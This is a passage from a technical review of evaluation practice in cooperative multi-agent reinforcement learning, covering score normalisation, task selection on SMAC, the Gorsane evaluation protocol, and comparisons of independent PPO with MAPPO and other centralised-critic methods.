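How tasks are weighted also affects a pooled result. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) compared PPO with Q-learning on nine StarCraft-like tasks, five maps of the cooking game Overcooked and two MPE tasks, with ten seeds each. With equal weight per task, the StarCraft-like tasks would have supplied more than half of the result, so the paper averaged within each environment before pooling. PPO clearly outperformed Q-learning. However, "PPO" means independent PPO in Overcooked and MAPPO elsewhere, so the pooled result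 is good evidence about PPO versus Q-learning but no evidence about independent versus centralised training.

### Scores that depend on the other methods

Most cooperative environments have no human score to serve as a reference. Gorsane and colleagues recommend scaling by the lowest and highest returns among the methods in the comparison:

$$\frac{G-\min G_t}{\max G_t-\min G_t}$$

where $G$ is the return of one method on task $t$ and $G_t$ stands for the returns of all the methods on that task. A method's score then depends on which other methods the researcher decided to include, and this can change the ranking. In the next table, methods A and B first appear with baseline C alone, and then with both C and D.

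| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on task 1 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 14 |
| Return on task 2 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Average score without D | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.00 | – |
| Average score with D | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Without D, method B leads. Adding D, which fails on task 2, lowers the minimum on that task from 40 to 0. This raises A's score there from 0.50 to 0.83 and puts A ahead of B, even though no run of A or B has changed.

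*SACHI* (2026), which proposes a method for coordinating agents, uses a variant of this scale. It sets 0 and 1 at the lowest and highest mean returns among the baselines, excluding its own method, so scores can exceed 1. The proposed method therefore cannot shift the baselines' scores, but the choice of baselines still affects the scores. If the baselines' mean returns on a task range from 50 to 52, a new method with a return of 60 scores 5. Such a score would distort the mean, but the IQM discards it if fewer than a quarter of the scores are that high.

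Fixed reference points avoid the problem. A random policy's return can serve as 0 in any simulator, and a published return or the highest possible return can serve as 1. The probability of improvement needs no scale because it compares runs only within a task.

### Six maps or fourteen

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the scale. Gorsane and colleagues count 23 maps in SMAC, which had no compulsory set, so researchers could choose which maps to report after seeing their results. To show the danger, Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the data from the original SMAC paper, which had five runs of IQL, COMA, VDN and QMIX on each of 14 maps. Statistics pooled across all 14 maps supported the original conclusion that QMIX was the best of the four in both final performance and learning speed.

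They then kept six maps: corridor, bane_vs_bane, 2s_vs_1sc, 6h_vs_8z, 3s_vs_5z and 5m_vs_6m. They describe these as two easy, two medium and two hard, a common mix in published papers. On these maps, QMIX and VDN performed equally well, but VDN learned faster.

Part of the change comes from lost precision, since six maps give an interval about one and a half times as wide as 14 do. That cannot easily explain why VDN moved ahead on learning speed. Some of the six maps may also have been too hard to separate the two methods. Hu and colleagues' ordinary QMIX won no battles on corridor or 6h_vs_8z, and two methods that both lose every battle look equal. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so this single example shows that the choice can change the verdict but not how often it does. The subset looks unremarkable, and a reader who saw only those six maps would have no reason to suspect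 that the choice had affected the result.

### Maps that agents can win without looking

Even all 14 maps may test less than their users assumed. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could observe only their own identity and the number of steps since the battle began. Such an open-loop policy receives no information about where the enemies are or which teammates are still alive, so it can only learn which actions to take at each step. MAPPO and QMIX, the training procedures, still had access to the full state.

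MAPPO's open-loop agents did as well as agents with normal observations on four maps, including bane_vs_bane and 3s5z. They did much worse on 27m_vs_30m and 8m_vs_9m but still won many battles. They learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, where QMIX's open-loop agents did well. Both algorithms' open-loop agents failed on only four maps: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

In a second test, Ellis and colleagues tried to predict the joint values $Q_{\text{tot}}$ of trained QMIX teams with every feature of the state and observations blanked out. Predictions from the time step alone had a typical error below 12% of the mean value on every map tested except 5m_vs_6m.

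SMAC's battles always begin from the same positions with the same units and contain little randomness, so a team that has found a winning sequence of moves can repeat it almost exactly. Every agent knows the time step, so having to act on local observations barely hurts the team's performance. A strong result for independent learners on such maps is therefore weak evidence that they can cope with hidden information, and a centralised method's lead is weak evidence that it copes better. The maps can still test whether a method discovers a difficult joint manoeuvre, such as concentrating fire on one enemy at a time.

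SMACv2, the replacement, draws new teams and starting positions for every episode. It also has an optional mode in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it while in range, so a teammate may have to infer the enemy's presence from that agent's actions. Open-loop policies fail on the new maps. However, Gorsane and colleagues point to an argument that generated tasks make research less precise and progress harder to track. They accept fixed tasks for small, exact questions, provided the environment's designer chooses the tasks.

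### What published papers did

Gorsane and colleagues surveyed 75 papers on cooperative deep multi-agent learning that conferences accepted between 2016 and 2022. Half used a single environment and another 30% used two, according to Rutherford and colleagues' summary of the data. About 40% of the papers from 2021 had no ablation, which is a test of the proposed method with a component removed. By 2021, the best published win rates were at or near 100% on most of the 14 most popular SMAC maps, which left little room for a better method to improve on them.

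The survey found no clear standard for the number of runs, and most papers used few. The multi-agent studies in earlier sections mostly used three to ten runs.

Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, extended the data with 29 papers from April to December 2022. Most of what they found was stagnation:

| | Earlier papers | Papers from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Use MADDPG | 35.2% | 25.8% |
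| Measure of spread | 33.8% | 31% |
| Report evaluation runs | 75% (2021 peak) | 63% |

Singh and colleagues describe the second row as the share of papers that show a measure of spread, but it may be the share that lack a proper one, because 33.8% is suspiciously close to the third that Gorsane and colleagues found without one. Practice hardly changed on either reading.

The fall in MADDPG's use is also uncertain. The percentages match 25 of 71 papers and 8 of 31, so the totals seem to differ slightly from 75 and 29. If we treat the papers as a sample of the field's habits, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 10. None of the new papers used COMA, and 16.1% used MAPPO. Singh and colleagues see the decline of COMA and MADDPG as a move to stronger baselines, which is reasonable given how badly both perform on current tasks.

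The paper also reports that independent learners became rarer as baselines, and its conclusion describes them as absent. This decline is harder to welcome than the other, because without independent learners a table of results cannot show that any method gains from centralisation.

### The protocol line by line

Gorsane and colleagues turned the lessons of their survey into a default protocol, which researchers can adopt without designing their own:

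| Item | Default |
|---|---|
| Training steps | 2 million off-policy, 20 million on-policy |
| Training runs | 10 per method and task |
| Evaluation during training | 32 episodes every 10,000 steps |
| Measures | Return in every case, plus the environment's own measure, such as win rate |
| Result per task | Mean return at each evaluation, with a 95% interval |
| Final score of a run | Mean of 320 episodes with the best joint policy from training, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
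| Result per environment | IQM and optimality gap with stratified bootstrap intervals, probability of improvement, performance profiles |
| Plots and tables | Every task and every environment, plus the ablations |
| Published record | All settings, code details and computing needs, with raw data and code |

The pooled statistics are computed from a grid of final scores, with one row per run and one column per task. The optimality gap is redundant given the mean. This scale keeps every score between 0 and 1, so the gap equals one minus the mean.

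Under the protocol, researchers should use more than one environment, tune all baselines with the same computing budget, and include at least the best published competitor of the same kind. For example, they should compare a new off-policy, value-based method with the best existing one. This rule makes sense for measuring progress within a family of methods, but it does not require an independent learner as a baseline, so a paper could follow the whole protocol without showing whether centralised training helped.

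### Objections

The most obvious objection is the amount of computation required. On 14 maps, ten runs of 2 million steps come to 280 million steps for each off-policy method, and an on-policy method needs ten times as many. Each run of 2 million steps also includes 200 evaluations, or 6,400 episodes, which add about 19% to the number of simulated steps if a battle lasts 60 steps. Singh and colleagues warn that the required number of runs can take a lot of computation even in SMACv2, because it still depends on a complete video game.

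Faster simulators have weakened this objection since 2023. Rutherford and colleagues rewrote popular environments so that simulation and training both run on one graphics processor. They completed 1,024 runs of QMIX on an MPE task in 198.4 seconds, while one run with PyMARL, an older library, took an hour and ten minutes. SMAX, their substitute for StarCraft, copies its maps but doesn't run the game. A PPO run on SMAX takes about ten minutes and a Q-learning run about an hour, so running ten seeds on each of nine tasks, one after another, would take about 15 hours with PPO and 90 with Q-learning.

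The saving does not apply to every task. Q-learning stores past experience in the graphics processor's memory, so Rutherford and colleagues had to leave Hanabi and the largest SMAX maps out of their comparison. SMAX also only approximates SMAC, with simpler dynamics and a different computer opponent, so results on SMAX may not hold on SMAC.

A second difficulty is that the same defaults have to work for very different tasks. The defaults of 32 episodes, 10,000 steps and 2 million steps are the most common values in the surveyed papers, and Gorsane and colleagues acknowledge that early work on SMAC dominates those papers. Ten thousand steps are 400 episodes of the climbing game but far fewer in an environment with long episodes. Gorsane and colleagues ask the designers of each environment to set better values, which seems right, but the problem remains in each environment until its designers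 do so.

The default of ten runs has a similar weakness. Gorsane and colleagues took this number from the work on pooled Atari scores, where ten runs per game are plenty. Papers that follow the protocol should also report results for each task, but ten runs on one task can detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so a paper can meet the standard without having reliable results for any single task.

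Atif and colleagues raised a different complaint in 2026, that the protocol compares methods only with each other and never with random play, so it cannot show when none of them learned. Scaling by the best and worst method makes this worse. If VDN and IQL were compared alone on the four-robot warehouse, where neither learned, VDN's mean would be at the top of the scale and IQL's at the bottom.

A random baseline takes little compute and would detect this case, but the experiment by Atif and colleagues shows that it is not enough. On their larger grid, all the trained agents beat random opponents in all ten seeds, and trained predators caught random prey 1.14 to 1.45 times as fast as random predators did. Yet the agents had reached only about half of the 11.3 million possible states, most of them once or twice, and the rule for breaking ties still determined which method won. Atif and colleagues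 therefore propose measuring what share of the possible states the agents have visited. This is easy with a table of values but much harder with neural networks, where states rarely repeat exactly.

### Uptake in software and recent papers

The protocol has spread more readily in software than in experiments. Its reporting tools are free to use, and Bettini, Prorok and Moens (2023) built them into *BenchMARL*, a training library. BenchMARL writes results in the same format as the Mava framework, so researchers can analyse results from both together. Pretorius, Tessera and colleagues (2021) developed Mava largely at InstaDeep, the company where much of the work on the protocol also took place.

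BenchMARL is also well suited to studying centralisation. It includes PPO, DDPG and SAC, each with either a local or a centralised critic, and lets the user switch parameter sharing on or off for each. The user can set up a two-by-two comparison of base algorithm and critic with little more than a list of algorithm names. The first published results cover nine algorithms on three robot tasks, with IQM curves and 95% stratified bootstrap intervals. However, they use three seeds, which is too few for such intervals even after pooling tasks, and far too few for each task alone.

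Formanek and colleagues used ten seeds and performance profiles in 2024 but gave each task's result as a mean and standard deviation. *SACHI* reports the IQM, mean, median and optimality gap with bootstrap intervals, and averages each run over the last 5% of training instead of re-testing the best policy. *GARDEN* (2026), which automates reward design for teams, trains ten seeds per condition and reuses the same seeds for every reward. It reports means and standard errors without an IQM, and it expresses Overcooked returns as a percentage of the mean under the game's own reward, a fixed reference that does not depend on the other baselines. These papers follow different parts of the protocol, and three are too few to establish how common any part has become.

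*GARDEN* also has variation from its reward search, which the protocol does not cover. The system searched for each reward only once, then trained ten teams with it. The ten seeds measure how much training varies under that reward, but a second search might have produced a better or worse one, and *GARDEN* states that its error bars exclude variation between searches.

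## Independent PPO against centralised PPO: one comparison through successive papers

Comparing independent PPO with MAPPO is a good test of centralisation because the two should differ only in the critic's input. Researchers have compared them on SMAC since 2020, and the results look contradictory. On the map "corridor", published win rates for MAPPO include 0%, 3%, 98% and 100%. The critics in these experiments had different inputs.

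### The 2020 comparison

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained independent PPO on 16 SMAC maps. They took their MAPPO figures from an anonymous manuscript of September 2020, probably an early version of the paper by Yu and colleagues. The table gives median win rates, in percent, after 10 million steps.

| Map | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 |
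| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 |
| 3m | 100 | 99.9 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100 | 100 |

This table alone is weak evidence about critics, because the two columns come from different programs with different tuning. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe their tuning as mild, but they chose the learning rate, network type, batch size and number of past observations separately for each map. They also don't state how many seeds they used.

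A second, more informative experiment in the same paper replaced the local critic in the paper's own code with one that saw the full state. Win rates fell substantially on a selection of hard maps. Different code therefore can't explain the whole gap, although the settings the paper lists are for independent PPO and may not have suited the full-state critic.

They also asked why independent PPO did so much better than older independent learners. PPO uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update. Their version also clips changes to the critic's estimates. Without either kind of clipping, the method did poorly on all six maps they tested. Clipping the policy was essential, but clipping the critic helped only on some maps, such as corridor and MMM2.

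They tested whether clipping helps only by slowing learning, but the unclipped version still did worse with a lower learning rate. They suggest that clipping protects independent learners from non-stationarity by preventing sudden, damaging policy changes. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, since PPO also uses clipping for single agents, which have no teammates. The ablation does show that a poor result for one independent learner may come from its update rule rather than its independence.

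### Near ties with six seeds

Yu and colleagues ran independent and centralised PPO in one codebase on 23 SMAC maps, with six seeds and at most 10 million steps. Their centralised critic received the simulator's global state and the agent's own observation. The main version removed duplicate features, and an alternative version kept them. The table gives median win rates on five of the harder maps, with standard deviations in brackets.

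| Map | MAPPO, main version | MAPPO, with duplicates | Independent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 100.0 (1.2) | 98.4 (0.8) | 98.4 (3.1) |
| MMM2 | 90.6 (2.8) | 87.5 (5.1) | 86.7 (7.3) |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 (2.5) | 88.3 (1.2) | 87.5 (2.3) |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 (34.0) | 63.3 (19.2) | 82.8 (19.1) |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 (2.4) | 85.9 (3.8) | 69.5 (11.8) |

The main version of MAPPO ties with independent PPO on 14 of the 23 maps and leads on the other nine. If each of those nine results were a coin toss, all nine would favour the same algorithm only about 0.4% of the time, so the lead is probably not just luck. But it is very small, below 4 percentage points on eight of the nine maps, and the version of MAPPO with duplicate features leads independent PPO on six maps and trails on five. On most of SMAC, any advantage from the centralised critic is no larger than the effect of removing duplicate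 features from its input.

The exception is 27m_vs_30m, which has the largest team. If we treat the medians as means, Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.004 and a 95% interval for MAPPO's lead of roughly 12 to 37 points. A Bonferroni correction for 23 maps raises the p-value to between 0.05 and 0.1, so this map alone would not settle the question.

Some gaps also depended on when training stopped. Yu and colleagues recorded results at the shorter training lengths used for RODE, the role-learning method. At those lengths, MAPPO scored 51.6% on MMM2 against 26.6% for independent PPO, and 71.9% on 3s5z against 84.4%. By the end of training, the first gap had shrunk to 4 points and the second had disappeared. The early results varied a lot between seeds, so they are only weak evidence that the critic affects learning speed.

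It is hard to judge how evenly Yu and colleagues tuned MAPPO and independent PPO. They state that the search for QMIX and MADDPG was as large as the one for the PPO methods. However, the options they list for MPE give 2,304 combinations for MAPPO and 96 for MADDPG, so perhaps they did not try every combination. They list the chosen settings for MAPPO on each map but none for independent PPO. If independent PPO ran with settings chosen for MAPPO, its near ties with MAPPO are more impressive than they look.

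Both methods shared network weights across agents in SMAC, and this mattered far more than the critic's input. Yu and colleagues also trained MAPPO with separate networks for each agent on ten maps. Averaging their published medians over those maps gives:

| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| MAPPO, shared weights | 94.6% |
| Independent PPO, shared weights | 93.0% |
| MAPPO, separate weights | 64.0% |

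Removing global information from the critic lowers performance by less than 2 points, while giving each agent its own networks lowers it by about 31. Separate tuning might have narrowed the second gap. Still, the success of "independent" PPO in SMAC is weak evidence about agents that train without sharing anything.

### Hanabi and the particle environments

The critic's input made a clearer difference in Hanabi, where MAPPO's critic could also see the player's own hidden cards. Yu and colleagues report these average scores over at least three seeds:

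| Players | MAPPO | Independent PPO | MAPPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 2.29 |

With five players, the spreads are 0.10 for MAPPO and 0.56 for independent PPO. If these are standard deviations over three seeds, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about 1.0 to 3.6 points. The lead also grows steadily with team size, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

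Hidden cards alone don't explain the growth, because the centralised critic gains the same kind of information in the two-player game, where it brings no advantage. Larger teams may make the return harder for a local critic to predict, since it depends on more teammates whose policies are changing. Tuning is another possible explanation. The Hanabi settings that Yu and colleagues list are for the two-player game, and they may have suited MAPPO better than independent PPO when carried over to five players.

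In MPE, with ten seeds, independent PPO ended slightly below MAPPO on two communication tasks.

### One name for several critics

The 2020 manuscript's MAPPO won no battles on corridor, while Yu and colleagues' MAPPO won all of them. The ICLR 2024 blog post *Is MAPPO All You Need in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* traces such differences to the code. It compares four critics using the code released with earlier papers. In each case, the policy receives only the agent's own observation. Win rates are in percent.

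| Critic's input | Name in the post | corridor | 5m_vs_6m | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 27m_vs_30m | MMM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global state only | MAPPO | 3 | 26 | 53 | 95 | 93 |
| Own observation only | IPPO | 98 | 88 | 84 | 75 | 87 |
| Global state and own features | MAPPO-FP | 100 | 89 | 85 | 94 | 90 |
| Global state and a fixed random vector for each agent | Noisy-MAPPO | 100 | 89 | 87 | 100 | 96 |

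The post doesn't give the number of seeds or any measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be noise. The 95-point gap on corridor between the local critic and the state-only critic is much too large to dismiss as noise, and the 2020 comparison found an 80-point gap in the same direction. The figures for independent PPO and MAPPO-FP are also within 6 points of those in Yu and colleagues' paper on every map.

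The last row is the most surprising. Adding the random vector raised the win rate on corridor from 3% to 100%, even though the vector stays fixed throughout training, contains no information about the battle and only lets the critic tell the agents apart.

With only the global state as input, the critic gives every agent the same value at each moment. The reward is shared too, so every agent receives the same estimate of how much better than expected things went. If the global state is complete, the correct value is also the same for all agents, because they share one return. Separate values therefore don't give each agent its proper share of the credit. The random vector cannot make the value more accurate, so its benefit must come from how the networks learn.

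The post suggests that different values for each agent improve exploration, act like an ensemble of critics, or assign credit implicitly, but doesn't test these explanations separately. The researchers who proposed the random vector gave a different explanation, that noise keeps the policies from overfitting to biased gradient estimates.

Critics also differ in how they handle dead units. When a unit dies in SMAC, its own observation becomes all zeros apart from its identifier, so a local critic gets a simple, consistent input. A centralised critic still receives the changing state of the battle. Yu and colleagues replaced this input with zeros and the identifier, which clearly improved MAPPO. A centralised critic without this change is therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to whether global information is useful.

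These details narrow the claims of the earlier papers. The 2020 experiments are evidence that a local critic beats a state-only critic on some maps, but not that it beats centralised critics in general. *Is MAPPO All You Need in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* concludes that MAPPO does not outperform independent PPO, but it uses the name MAPPO only for the version with the state-only critic and classes MAPPO-FP as independent PPO with global information. Yu and colleagues count MAPPO-FP as MAPPO because its critic takes centralised input. Two papers with nearly the same numbers can therefore appear to disagree.

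Even the post uses the name MAPPO inconsistently. In its code analysis, the name refers to a critic that receives the simulator's global state. Where the post cites an experiment by Yu and colleagues, the name refers to a critic that receives all the agents' observations joined together, which is a different and much longer input.

### Why the two critics can give the same expected update

The near ties are less surprising in light of a theorem from Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It concerns a centralised critic $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$ that sees the histories $\mathbf{h}$ and actions $\mathbf{a}$ of all agents, and a local critic $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ that sees only those of agent $i$. A fully trained local critic predicts the average return over everything its teammates might have seen and done:

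$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\mid h_i,a_i\big]$$

Agent $i$'s policy update multiplies the critic's value by $\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$, which depends only on its own history and action. The teammates' part can therefore be averaged out first:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i,a_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\big]$$

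The left side is the expected update with the centralised critic, and the right side is the expected update with the local one.

In the climbing game, for example, a centralised critic quickly learns that the best pair of actions pays 11. But when agent 1 tries its action from that pair with a partner who acts at random, the critic supplies 11, −30 or 0, depending on the partner's action. These average to −6.3, the value a local critic would learn, so agent 1 avoids the action with either critic. In 50 runs per method, teams with either critic settled on the joint action that pays 5, while a joint controller always found the best pair.

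The theorem assumes that both critics have converged to the true values for the current policies, which never quite happens because the policies keep changing. It also assumes that the agents' policies have the same form under both critics and that the updates use fresh experience. The 2021 proof cuts histories to a fixed length, but Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove the result without that restriction in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

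### Where a centralised critic adds variance

Equal averages do not mean equally noisy updates. In Lyu and colleagues' Morning Game, one agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk pays 3, pickles with vodka pays 1, and the other combinations pay nothing. If the partner chooses at random, a local critic always values cereal at 1.5. A centralised critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on the partner, so the updates have the same average but vary more. In general, the added variance depends on

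$$\mathrm{Var}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\mid h_i,a_i\big]$$

which is how much the joint value changes with things agent $i$ cannot see or control. It is never negative, so with perfect critics the centralised one can only match the local one or be noisier.

Real critics involve a trade-off. The local critic has to learn an average from rewards that switch between 3 and 0, while the centralised critic learns the values quickly because its input includes the cause of each reward. The local critic's estimates may therefore be less accurate early in training.

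Lyu and colleagues compared centralised and local critics in simple actor-critic methods, using 20 runs for most comparisons. The two critics performed similarly in most environments, including SMAC. The local critic did better in several navigation tasks, and its advantage in a pursuit task grew as the grid was enlarged from 4×4 to 12×12. The larger grids made the teammates' observations more varied.

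These results do not carry over directly to PPO, because the critics of independent PPO and MAPPO don't take actions as input. In the Morning Game, both critics would predict the average reward, which is then subtracted from the reward received, so the two methods would make identical updates. In longer tasks, a centralised critic can reduce the noise, because access to the state helps it predict which episodes were going to go well anyway.

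### When a state-only critic is biased

A critic that sees the state but not the agents' histories can be wrong on average, even after perfect training. Lyu and colleagues showed this in 2024 with Dec-Tiger, a task where a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Each of the two agents can listen for the tiger, with 85% accuracy, or open a door. They receive a reward of 20 if they open the safe door together and −100 if they open different doors.

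Suppose both agents always listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. If both have heard the tiger on the left twice, they are 99.9% certain where it is, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 19.9. A state-only critic receives the tiger's location but not what the agents have heard, so it averages over well-informed and badly informed teams. It assigns listening a value of −18.2 wherever the tiger is and whatever the agents have heard, so they get no credit for gathering information.

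The state-only critic is unbiased if averaging its values over the possible states gives the correct value for every joint history:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=\mathbb{E}_{s\mid\mathbf{h}}\big[Q(s,\mathbf{a})\big]$$

This holds if knowing the histories doesn't help predict future returns once we know the state, as when every agent can see the whole state and chooses its actions using only that. It fails if each state is equally likely under two histories but the agents behave differently after them.

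Giving the critic both the state and the joint history removes the bias, though in theory it adds even more variance. Lyu and colleagues recommend this combination because it performed well in their experiments. The textbook-style *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also calls state-only critics incorrect. It defines MAPPO with a critic that takes the joint history as input, so the name now covers another kind of critic.

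It is tempting to blame this bias for the 3% on corridor, but PPO weakens the effect. It estimates how much better than expected an action turned out by combining the critic's values $V$ with a long series of actual rewards:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\big(r_{t+l}+\gamma V_{t+l+1}-V_{t+l}\big)$$

If $\lambda$ is 1 and the sum runs to the end of the episode, the later values cancel, leaving the observed return minus $V_t$. Subtracting $V_t$ does not change the average update, because $V_t$ does not depend on the agent's current action, so a state-only critic would cause no bias. Both Schroeder de Witt and colleagues and Yu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95, so some bias can remain. The random vector is also evidence against this explanation, since it restored performance without giving the critic any information about the agents' histories.

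### TABX in 2026

SMAC's maps are fixed, so researchers cannot easily vary how much a critic gains from global information. Lee, Oh and Lee (2026), in *TABX*, built a battle simulator that lets them vary this. Its units see only a fan-shaped area in front of them, and bushes can hide enemies. In some scenarios, such as "crossfire" and "vsrangers", an agent's own view is enough to predict the outcome. In "clover" and "ribbon", enemies start hidden or out of view, so only a centralised critic can use information about them.

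They trained both methods with five seeds on eight scenarios. Independent PPO won more often in crossfire, vsrangers and ambush, while MAPPO had the highest average performance when trained teams from all the tested methods fought each other. To test the critics, they replayed many episodes with the trained policies and compared the average returns with the critics' predictions. The centralised critic's errors were substantially smaller than the independent critic's in scenarios that depend on global information, and about the same or slightly smaller where local views were enough.

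This is good evidence that the value of global information to the critic depends on the task, but weaker evidence about which method trains the better team. The shaded bands show only one standard error, too narrow for a reliable comparison with five seeds. If MAPPO's critic received only the global state, its weaker results might also have the same cause as the failure on corridor.

Lee, Oh and Lee report a correlation of −0.82 between the critic's error and the return, and infer that better predictions lead to better performance. Causation could also run the other way, because the returns of a team that wins nearly every battle are easy to predict. Lee et al. describe their experiments as mainly illustrative.

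### Inputs, tuning, seeds or tasks

The critic's input is the best-supported explanation for the reversal on corridor. Win rates there were 0% and 3% with state-only critics, and 98% to 100% with critics whose input also distinguished the agents. Tuning may also have contributed, since a separate search might have found settings that work with the state-only critic.

Code and tuning affect the win rates. Independent PPO used a local critic in both the 2020 paper and Yu and colleagues' later study, but its win rate rose from 80% to 98.4% on corridor and from 60% to 84.4% on 6h_vs_8z. These increases of 18 and 24 points are far larger than the gap between independent PPO and MAPPO on nearly every map in the later study.

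Seed noise could account for most of the remaining small gaps on individual maps. With six seeds, a test has at least 80% power only for differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. This threshold is about 10 points on MMM2, where MAPPO led by 4, and more than 40 points on 6h_vs_8z, where some runs of independent PPO seem to have failed. The data on these maps are compatible with both no difference and a difference large enough to matter.

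Once the critic's input is well designed, whether global information helps seems to depend on the task. On 27m_vs_30m, every centralised critic in the two later SMAC studies beat the local one, including the state-only critic that failed on corridor. MAPPO also led in five-player Hanabi and in two of the three warehouse tasks. Large teams and hidden information may be part of the reason, but neither predicts the result reliably. MAPPO's clearest warehouse lead came in a task with only four robots, and independent PPO matched MAPPO in two-player Hanabi despite the hidden cards.

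## Which reported cooperative gains survived re-evaluation

Independent PPO and MAPPO perform similarly on most StarCraft maps when their critics have well-designed inputs. But most published gains come from methods not based on PPO. Several groups have since rerun such methods in shared code or tried them on tasks their inventors did not choose. Some of the gains held up, but many shrank or disappeared.

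### MADDPG against independent learners

MADDPG did badly in the 25-task benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues. It trailed independent advantage actor-critic (IA2C), a simpler relative of PPO that makes only one update per batch of experience, on 18 of the 19 tasks that were not matrix games. The two methods scored about the same on the six matrix games. In one Foraging task, where four agents search a 15×15 grid for five food items, MADDPG's return was 0.12 out of a possible 1, while IA2C's was 0.93.

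IA2C had ten times as many environment steps, which may explain part of this gap. However, independent Q-learning (IQL) had the same number of steps as MADDPG and still beat it on 16 of the 19 tasks. MADDPG scored higher only on two warehouse tasks where neither method learned anything and on Speaker-Listener (−13.56, against −18.36 for IQL). Lowe and colleagues had found MADDPG's clearest advantage on this kind of communication task in 2017.

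These results contradict the impression that MADDPG generally outperforms independent learners, at least when actions are discrete. They are much weaker evidence about whether its centralised critic helps, because MADDPG's biased gradient for discrete actions may have caused the low returns, and the benchmark does not include independent DDPG, which would have the same bias.

### Changing only the critic

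The benchmark contains two pairs of methods that differ almost only in their critic. MAA2C is IA2C with a critic that takes the environment state as input, and MAPPO differs from independent PPO in the same way. The table shows how much the centralised critic raised the maximum return in nine tasks. An asterisk marks p < 0.05 in Welch's test, assuming the published ± figures are standard deviations. Neither pair differs significantly on the other ten tasks.

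| Task | Gain for A2C | Gain for PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Listener | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Spread | 4.5* | 0.3 |
| Adversary | −0.1 | −0.9* |
| 3s5z | 1.4 | 7.0* |
| corridor | −9.6* | −0.8 |
| MMM2 | −0.3 | 6.4* |
| 3s_vs_5z | 2.3* | −1.2 |
| Warehouse, Tiny 4p | 6.2 | 17.6* |
| Warehouse, Small 4p | 3.8* | 7.2* |

Seven significant differences favour the centralised critic and two favour the local one. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences in 38 tests, so the centralised critic probably helps more often than it harms. But Small 4p is the only task where it produces a significant gain for both algorithms. Neither gain would pass a Bonferroni correction for 38 tests, though it is unlikely that both arose by chance.

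Papoudakis and colleagues explain the pattern by what the agents can see. Each warehouse robot observes only a 3×3 patch of floor, and four robots easily block one another in the narrow passages, while two rarely meet. They argue that in fully observable tasks both critics have the same information and should do equally well. This explanation fits the warehouse results, but it fits Spread less well, because they class that task as fully observable and MAA2C still gained there. On corridor, where agents have a limited view, MAA2C got less than half of IA2C's return.

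The gain in Speaker-Listener is much smaller than first reported. In the original experiments, MADDPG's listeners succeeded more than twice as often as those of independent DDPG. In the benchmark, MAA2C's return was −10.71 ± 0.38 and IA2C's was −12.60 ± 3.62, which is not a significant difference. IA2C's mean and spread would fit four runs near −10.8, as good as MAA2C's, and one near −19.8. Newer independent learners can therefore learn this task, and the centralised critic may mainly prevent occasional failures. Five seeds are too few to tell how often such failures happen.

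QMIX's advantage over IQL held up better. Both methods are off-policy and were trained for the same number of steps. QMIX had the higher return on all four particle tasks and on four of the five StarCraft maps, for example 18.40 against 13.69 on MMM2. On the fifth map, 3s_vs_5z, IQL had the best result of all nine algorithms. Neither method was consistently better in Foraging, and on one task IQL reached 0.54 and QMIX 0.15. Better credit assignment may account for part of QMIX's gains.

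### Memory as a hidden difference

A baseline can also score lower because its network has no memory. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* compared independent and centralised methods with five seeds each. In one task, Simple Reference, each of two agents knows only the other's target and has to communicate it. Independent PPO and an independent deep Q-network both settled at lower scores than the centralised methods. Adding memory to the Q-network raised its score to about the level of the centralised methods. If the comparison had included only the version without memory, the whole gap would have appeared to come from centralised training.

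MAPPO did equally well in this task with and without memory, so its critic does seem to have helped compared with independent PPO. The paper used untuned default settings throughout, so it is hard to be sure.

Memory had the opposite effect in a cooperative version of the video game Space Invaders. The Q-network without memory did well, while QMIX and COMA, which had memory, did worse. MAPPO without memory did even better than the Q-network, which is surprising because the players can pass through each other and hardly need to coordinate. The paper suggests that independent learners suffer from the noisy team reward, since a player can receive a large reward after doing nothing. But the independent learners did about as well with the team reward as with individual ones, which counts against this explanation.

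### Learning from recorded data

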